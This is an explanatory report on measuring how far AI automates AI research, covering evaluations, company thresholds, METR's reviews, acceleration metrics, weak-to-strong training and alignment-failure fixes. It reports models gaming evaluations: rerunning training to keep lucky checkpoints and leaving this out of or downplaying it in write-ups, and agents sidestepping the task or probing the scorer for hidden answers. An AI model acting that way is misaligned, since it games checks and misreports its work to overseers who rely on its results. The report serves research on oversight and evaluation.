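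Neither came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If a person has to check every result for such selection, the models save much less work than they appear to.

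The training data for two newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so part of the difficulty is in implementing a good idea once a model has it.

The 15% doesn't mean "15% as good as a human researcher", because SDPO is a published success, and many human attempts to improve training fail and are never published. Epoch doesn't report what a typical researcher would have achieved with the same chips and no internet access. TasteVal's human comparison is fairer in this respect because people and models worked under the same limits.

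### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips to write a paper on each question. Researchers from the original projects then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

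They rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 and the other 1 on a six-point scale. The model had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the model to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

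The model's first ideas were reasonable too, and resembled the ones the human researchers started with. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too quickly. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. One reviewer, David Africa, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

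The model could also ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its drafts, and in fifteen rounds that reviewer never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewer's criticisms matched those the human experts made later. The model responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never started again with a new approach. On both projects, it left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, they repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. Sol used a better dataset and spent its $3,000 in just over two days instead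 of leaving most of it unused, but it otherwise failed in similar ways.

### Work at Epoch AI

In November 2026 Epoch tried newer models on tasks from its own research and data analysis about AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

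The models did best at analysing a data centre, a more clearly defined task on which two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve their work without outside help.

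### Whether the results conflict

Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different models. Opus 5.5 produced TasteVal's headline result, but it took no part in Epoch's training-method test or in the study of unpublished papers. The models that did were mostly weaker:

| Model | TasteVal compute multiplier | TasteVal performance multiplier | Result on a larger project |
|---|---|---|---|
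| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 | 15% of SDPO's gain; no new contribution on the unpublished question |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | Both papers rejected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | Partly rebuilt SDPO but did not match it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | Tried SDPO and gave up |

Even so, newer models can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8's final scores in TasteVal were as good as the best expert's, yet its papers were far from acceptable. Fable 5.1 beat the experts in TasteVal but couldn't make a published method work, even though it probably already knew how the method worked.

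Coding skill doesn't explain the difference for Opus 4.8 either. Jaffe and Sherburn let it do TasteVal's tasks alone, writing its own code, and its compute multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84.

A better explanation is that TasteVal does several of the hardest parts of a project for the model. It supplies the question and a reliable score after each experiment, so a model soon finds out when its approach isn't working. The held-out test limits how much a model can gain by selecting lucky results. TasteVal also doesn't let the Researcher stop until it has used up the budget. Opus 4.8 stopped early on both unpublished papers, giving up on ideas when it had no score to show that they deserved another try.

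The results from the two kinds of test can therefore both be right. TasteVal is good evidence that models have become efficient at improving something measurable, and the larger projects are early evidence that models are still poor at deciding what to measure and when to start again. How much this limits automated AI research depends on how much of the work at the leading companies is improving well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know, and no public measurement answers the question.

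## Company thresholds and measures of faster AI progress

AI companies have written rules for what they will do once AI can automate their research. Most of the thresholds describe outcomes, such as a model that could replace the research staff or a doubling in the pace of progress. Each company decides what evidence shows that it has reached a threshold. Outcome-based thresholds avoid tying a major decision to a benchmark that may soon saturate, but someone still has to estimate the outcome from incomplete data.

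### What Anthropic counts as automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has a threshold for automated R&D that the company currently applies only to AI research. Either of two findings is enough to cross it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
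- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. Over two such years, it would grow by a factor of $9^2 = 81$. To reach that in one year while training compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of $81/3 = 27$, or $3^3$, which is three years of normal efficiency gains.

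Anthropic has reworded this test twice since February 2026. Some readers thought the original wording might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress. Under the July revision, steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend might simply continue. In a drug trial, by contrast, keeping patients stable counts as a benefit if they would otherwise have got worse.

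Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, when an earlier version was in force, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish Risk Reports that outsiders review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

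Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

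### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also had thresholds for both replacing researchers and speeding up progress:

| Company | Replacing researchers | Faster progress | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | All its research scientists and engineers | Double the earlier rate | Security, logging and alignment goals |
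| OpenAI (April 2025) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security against theft of the model |

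OpenAI also had a lower level, which a model reached if its effect was like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That level required tighter security. Google DeepMind used early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold. Both companies revise these documents often and may have changed their wording since 2025. Anthropic issued five versions of its own document between February and July 2026.

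A measured speed-up of two and a half times could cross Anthropic's threshold but would be only halfway to OpenAI's. Neither company can base its number on past cases, because no company has yet automated its research. One researcher interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger doubted that anyone could choose a good number. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes this researcher's view that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger of an intelligence explosion.

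### METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, after METR had tested it. METR (2026) tried to determine whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research there while Anthropic was developing the model. The first question requires a forecast based on the model's abilities. The second is about what had already happened, so test scores for the new model can't answer it.

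METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning using previously rated arguments. The speedrun has an objective score, like the tasks in TasteVal, whereas judging an argument is closer to the parts of research that a program can't grade. Three weeks earlier, METR's (2026) review of Claude Mythos 5.1 also used Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

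For Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic and trends from earlier models, and less on these tests. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For both models, Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR took no payment for either review. It did not set out to check whether Opus 5.5 had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

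In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic itself concluded that the model was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research but "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It also reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with both conclusions.

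The conclusion about replacing researchers fits the evidence from larger projects, where models of that year still failed at much of the work. The conclusion about pace was less clear-cut. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

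METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In observations dated September 23, METR (2026) judged the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of the model's speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It referred readers to the study it had since carried out inside Anthropic for a broader view of automation there.

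### Measuring progress itself

Two measures capture the pace of AI progress more directly than any test of a single model. One is *compute efficiency*, or how much less compute developers need each year to train a model to a given score. If a score took 90 units of compute last year and takes 30 this year, efficiency has tripled. This separates the effect of better methods from the effect of bigger computers. But a developer has to train a model with the new methods before it can make the comparison, and outsiders often don't know how much compute a company used.

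The other measure is the slope of a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method for placing test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a standard version, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting all the scores together gives each model a value of $C$, even if it took only some of the tests. When old benchmarks saturate, harder ones can join the same scale as long as some models have taken both.

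To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores of earlier models and another to those of later models, then divide the second slope by the first. METR did this with Anthropic's version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

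An interval that wide makes it hard to apply a threshold of two, because Anthropic's policy doesn't set a level of confidence. This estimate would be enough if Anthropic acted as soon as a doubling was plausible, but it would fall well short if Anthropic waited until a smaller speed-up was implausible, as a drug regulator usually would.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's because it contains more coding and agentic tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Todd would give more weight to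 Anthropic's index, since coding agents are more likely to speed up AI research.

Analysts also have to choose what shape of curve to fit. Epoch AI compares a straight line with a line that bends once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several smooth curves that get steeper. Someone who fits only a line with one bend might mistake a single jump, such as the arrival of reasoning models, for lasting acceleration.

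### Why the slope arrives late

A change in slope takes several model releases to detect. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. A company releases a model every two months, and the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the new slope is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar{t})^2}},$$

where $t_i$ is the release date of each model in years and $\bar{t}$ is their average. After six months there are four models and the standard error is 8.0 points a year. Even if the old slope were known exactly, the 95% interval for the speed-up would run from about 0.4 to 3.6. After a year there are seven models, and the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 2.7. By then the company has made two years of progress at the old rate.

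The slope also reflects work done well before a model's release, when researchers were using older AI tools. If the tools are improving quickly, the slope could understate the current speed-up.

### Separating AI from money and staff

Even a precise slope would not show what caused the change. Suppose that AI contributed nothing, but a company employed 1.5 times as many researchers and had twice as much compute for experiments as it needed to keep up the old pace. With the Cobb-Douglas function that Redwood Research favours for research speed, the result would be

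$$1.5^{0.55} \times 2^{0.45} \approx 1.7.$$

If other factors account for a 1.7-fold increase, AI would have to supply only the remaining factor of $2/1.7 \approx 1.2$ to produce a measured doubling, so crediting the whole doubling to AI would greatly overstate its contribution.

METR had better information than outsiders do, because its staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and saw internal data on headcount, training compute and AI use. Lorica reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025 than by October 2026.

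METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, in a doubling, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times its old rate. The actual pace would then be $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times what Anthropic could have expected without AI, which is below its threshold. On this reading, METR's estimate of a doubling is compatible with Anthropic's September statement that it had not seen a doubling *attributable to AI*. With progress without AI still at 1.2 times the old rate, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.4 times the old rate to meet both comparisons in the policy.

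The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The slope alone is weak support for that date, because two straight lines can show that progress got faster without showing that it is still getting faster. Most of the underlying benchmarks also have clear answers, and models have been much worse at research without clear answers.

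### Fourteen metrics for automated research

No single measure seems likely to settle these questions, so Chan, Padarath and their co-authors propose tracking fourteen. Besides capability and progress, they want to measure the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The metrics include:

| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| What AI can do | Tests on AI research tasks; randomised comparisons of people with and without AI |
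| How people use it | Staff surveys; use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time |
| How the company is changing | Researcher headcount; distribution of compute; capital share; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
| Progress | Improvements in compute efficiency |
| Oversight | Tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage; reviews of past defects; incidents in which AI subverts research |

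*Capital share* is the fraction of research spending that goes to capital, mainly compute, rather than to people. It should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when a company buys more chips. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute, a capital share of 75%. If it replaces half its researchers with AI and spends the savings on running the AI, the share rises to $3.5/4 = 87.5\%$. If it keeps everyone and builds a larger training cluster for another $4 billion, the share is $7/8$, which is also 87.5%.

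Headcount distinguishes these two cases because it halves in one and stays the same in the other. But it can mislead if AI makes each researcher more valuable, because a company may then hire more of them while AI does a growing share of the work. In that case, data on compute use would help by showing how much goes to AI agents doing research and how much to ordinary training runs. Time records could show whether researchers had moved from writing code to checking AI's work, or had stopped checking it.

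This is why Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best together. In their example, a company relies on AI for more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-generated research rises. Either trend might be tolerable alone, but the two combined would be a serious concern.

Chan and colleagues say companies can track headcount, compute and capital share fairly easily, but randomised comparisons take much more work. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. Governments could set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as capital share and the number of subversion incidents, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They particularly want companies to compare how fast AI is automating safety research and capability research, since an overall speed-up could hide safety work falling behind.

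### Comprehension audits as an alternative

Metrics can show that automation is increasing without showing when to stop. *Comprehension Audits*, an October 2026 paper, raises this objection by asking, "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" It also notes that many of the measures lag behind events. For example, a review of past defects has to wait until someone finds them.

The paper proposes a test of whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it. The people responsible then explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. As a group, they need thorough knowledge of the work's design, how its code behaves and how they carried it out, and good familiarity with its findings. They don't have to explain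 why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can reliably do so.

If they fail, they stop developing that work and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adopts further safeguards.

There are signs that such a test would find problems. The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects, code output has increased while human review comments per line have fallen, and code from automated accounts gets far fewer comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean that the code is better or that AI is doing some of the reviewing, so these figures are only indirect evidence that people understand less.

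Comprehension audits solve the problem of when to act by measuring how well a team understands its work instead of how fast AI is progressing. A team could understand its work perfectly while AI progress became dangerously fast, or fail an audit on a harmless piece of code. It is also unknown whether audit grades predict accidents or hidden misalignment, so the grade is another unvalidated surrogate. It does have an advantage over a slope or a capital share, because a team that fails can respond directly by stopping to learn the work it doesn't understand.

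### Confirming or reversing a decision

Regulators who grant a cancer drug accelerated approval can reverse the decision after a later trial. In AI, a company's conclusion that it has *not* crossed a threshold is the decision that most needs later confirmation, because the company then continues without the extra safeguards.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must discuss whether decisions to use powerful models internally between reports still look reasonable in light of new information. Outside review is required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information readers would need to assess the risk. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments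 were right. None of these procedures commits Anthropic to measure the pace of progress by a certain date, or to reverse a decision if the result reaches a certain value.

The pace test in OpenAI's 2025 rule included a form of confirmation, because a fivefold speed-up had to last for several months to meet it. If OpenAI relied on that test alone, very fast progress would therefore continue for months before the company halted development. Of these schemes, comprehension audits provide most clearly for reversal, because repeated failures lead to the withdrawal of affected releases.

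METR's work in the autumn of 2026 was the closest equivalent to a confirmatory trial. METR found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold by July 15, and published this sixteen weeks after that date. Cancer trials take years, but if AI progress had doubled in speed, sixteen weeks would bring more than seven months of progress at the old rate. Opus 5.5 had also been on sale for six weeks by then. A late reversal would also achieve less than withdrawing a drug, which protects future patients, because a company that withdrew a model would still have any successor the model had helped to design.

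## Weak-to-strong training: a high score that did not carry over

If AI speeds up the development of more capable systems, alignment research has to keep up, and AI companies hope to automate that too. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents had scored far higher than two human researchers on a stand-in for a central alignment problem, how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. One of the agents' methods made no measurable difference when Anthropic tried it on its Claude Sonnet 4 model.

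### A small model as the teacher

Developers align current models largely by having people compare answers and training the model to give the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably judge whether such code was safe to run, so it is unclear how a model trained on their judgments would behave.

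To study the problem in advance, Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisor with a small, weak model and the superhuman system with a larger, stronger one. Their experiments have three steps:

1. Train the weak model on correct answers to a task. It becomes the teacher and labels a new set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. Train the strong model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
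3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision. This is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%. The PGR is $(75 - 60)/(80 - 60) = 0.75$. A student that copied its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, would score 0, and one that did worse than its teacher would score below 0. Students can beat their teachers because a strong model may already have learned the relevant concept during its original training. The teacher's labels then only need to indicate which task to do.

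A large difference in PGR can correspond to a small difference in accuracy. In one text-classification test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher scored 68.2% and the ceiling was 72.2%. The students' accuracy ranged only from 67.0% to 71.1%, depending on the training method, but their PGR ranged from −0.29 to 0.75.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 trying to improve PGR. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher and student were openly available Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each agent got its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings and code, and a server scored their predictions.

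Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 cumulative hours), and the work cost about $18,000.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. But the agents cost $22 an hour, so a company could easily run many more of them.

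One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It prompts the strong model, before any training on the task, to choose between the two answers, and records how strongly the model leans towards one. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on similar examples, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, but the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability that A is better is

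$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37,$$

so the corrected label favours B.

### From chat data to Claude Sonnet 4

In the study's technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues calculated PGR on chat examples that the models had not trained on, including some from different collections. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they were choosing methods partly by their test scores. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

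In a stricter test, the researchers applied two of the methods to new tasks, judging whether maths solutions and code were correct. They could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. The best method carried over to both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much worse for code.

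The researchers then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat comparisons. The score on held-out data improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* does too. But the technical report identifies it as the method with a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, nobody in the study tried the 0.97 method at production scale.

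Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's preferences between answers, which were too weak on the production data to correct the teacher's labels. If the strong model in the earlier example had given A a 48% chance instead of 20%, the combined probability would have been 68%, and the teacher's label would have stood. The researchers suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly, because they had it choose A or B without reasoning first. They also think that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

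An earlier success with the same Claude model supports the idea that the researchers drew out its preferences badly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) designed a method that needs no teacher. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from the rest. The method worked on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and they then used a version of it to label 5,000 chat comparisons with the pretrained Claude Sonnet 4. An assistant trained on those labels scored as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. So people could get useful preferences out of this model, at least with a method they had designed and adapted for the purpose.

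One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often the agents' methods would carry over. Even if 80% of them did, a single attempt would fail 20% of the time. The model, the data and the training system also changed at once, so it is hard to tell which of these changes mattered. But the attempt shows that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a measurable gain on a large one.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

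Some agents raised PGR in ways unrelated to learning from a weak teacher. In the maths data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped solutions by which AI model had written them and used each group's track record. Agents also repeated the same training with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring run. They recovered some of the hidden answers by changing individual predictions and seeing how the score changed.

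Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

This is strong evidence that Goodhart's law applies to automated researchers. Keeping only the luckiest run could raise the score without any improvement in the method. If PGR varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 50 runs would score about 0.11 above the average. The heart drugs that improved a marker but raised deaths did so through effects their developers had not intended, whereas the agents spent hundreds of hours searching for anything that would raise the score.

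A common safeguard is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ in some way from the training data. The study tested maths on problems from another source and coding on harder problems, but some of the shortcuts still worked. Such a test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data, and running a program helps show whether it is correct however hard the problem is. A different kind of task, such as choosing between two chat answers, is more revealing because running code doesn't help there. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, and Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results.

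### From small models to large ones

Anyone who uses experiments on small models to choose an alignment method assumes that PGR on small models predicts PGR on large ones. Researchers can already test this on tasks with known answers, and the results so far are mixed.

Burns and colleagues tested students of many sizes from the GPT-4 family. With plain training on the teacher's labels, PGR on common language tasks rose with student size and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as students got larger. On the task most like Anthropic's, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, PGR was usually around 0.1 regardless of student size. Extrapolating from small students would therefore have underestimated large students' PGR on the language tasks and overestimated it on chess.

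The best training method can also depend on model size. Burns and colleagues encouraged the student during training to be confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, the change did slightly worse than plain training. The research group EleutherAI tried a similar change on a student with 8 billion parameters and found, at most, a small benefit. A company that screened methods only on small models might have discarded this method, much as a short trial with only laboratory measures would have missed the benefit of interferon.

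*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found that the gains depended on the student's size and on the gap between student and teacher. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that agents' methods for other alignment problems still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

A trial-level test would apply several dozen methods to both small and large models, then check whether those with bigger gains on the small models also had bigger gains on the large ones. This would be expensive but possible with existing models. The results above come from only a few methods, tested under different conditions.

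### From large models to superhuman ones

A separate claim is that PGR predicts how well people could supervise a superhuman system. Nobody can test this directly on tasks that people can't judge, because calculating PGR requires a model trained on correct answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related point that researchers have to predict how training will carry over to such tasks, since they can't evaluate performance on them directly.

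The case for the claim therefore depends on how closely the experiments resemble the future problem. Burns and colleagues identify two differences that could make current results too optimistic. First, a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it might learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes. Current strong models have not practiced imitating small models in this way, and in the experiments larger strong models copied fewer of their small supervisors' errors. Second, the strong models had probably seen people do similar tasks in their original training data, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in any human text.

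Some results suggest that these differences needn't prevent success. Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier to supervise a stronger vision model that had been trained without labels, and the stronger model still did significantly better than the classifier. In the study by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, people correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 60% of the time. The label-free method reached 80%, matching the result of training on the correct answers. A model can therefore beat people at a task without learning from their labels, although this was a narrow task with known answers.

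Other evidence suggests that good results may depend on unusually tidy data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods that use no labels for the target task. One of these methods looks for a pattern inside the model that separates true statements from false ones, and it was also part of an agent-designed method with a PGR of 0.93. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, most methods sorted claims by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

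They also tested whether the methods could detect malicious computer commands after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. Human supervisors of a powerful system might also have very few examples of the behaviour they most need to catch. No method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods themselves, or models that deliberately interfere with the process. But they warn that without correct answers to check against, a method's failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. EleutherAI concludes that people supervising a superhuman model would still need some answers more reliable than ordinary human judgment to verify that the training had worked.

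## Ten alignment failures: from benchmark scores to safer behaviour

Many familiar alignment failures have public benchmarks, whereas nobody has an answer key for supervising a superhuman model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic tried to fix ten of these familiar failures in small models. The agents raised the benchmark scores for all ten. The researchers then ran the improved models on tests the agents had not optimised for, including simulated conversations, to see whether the models behaved better outside the benchmarks.

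### Closing the headroom

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read earlier research, write a short paper proposing a training method, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to build on. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks the model had to improve on but never saw the test questions. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so most methods trained the open model on selected examples of its own output.

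The score for each benchmark is the share of the *headroom* closed, meaning the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

This is like PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across the $n$ benchmarks, $(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$. Suppose a model starts at 50% on three benchmarks and training raises its scores to 90%, 75% and 55%. Training has closed 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the headroom, so the geometric mean is $0.04^{1/3} \approx 0.34$. If the third score had stayed at 50%, the overall score would have been zero, however well the model did on the other two benchmarks.

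| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
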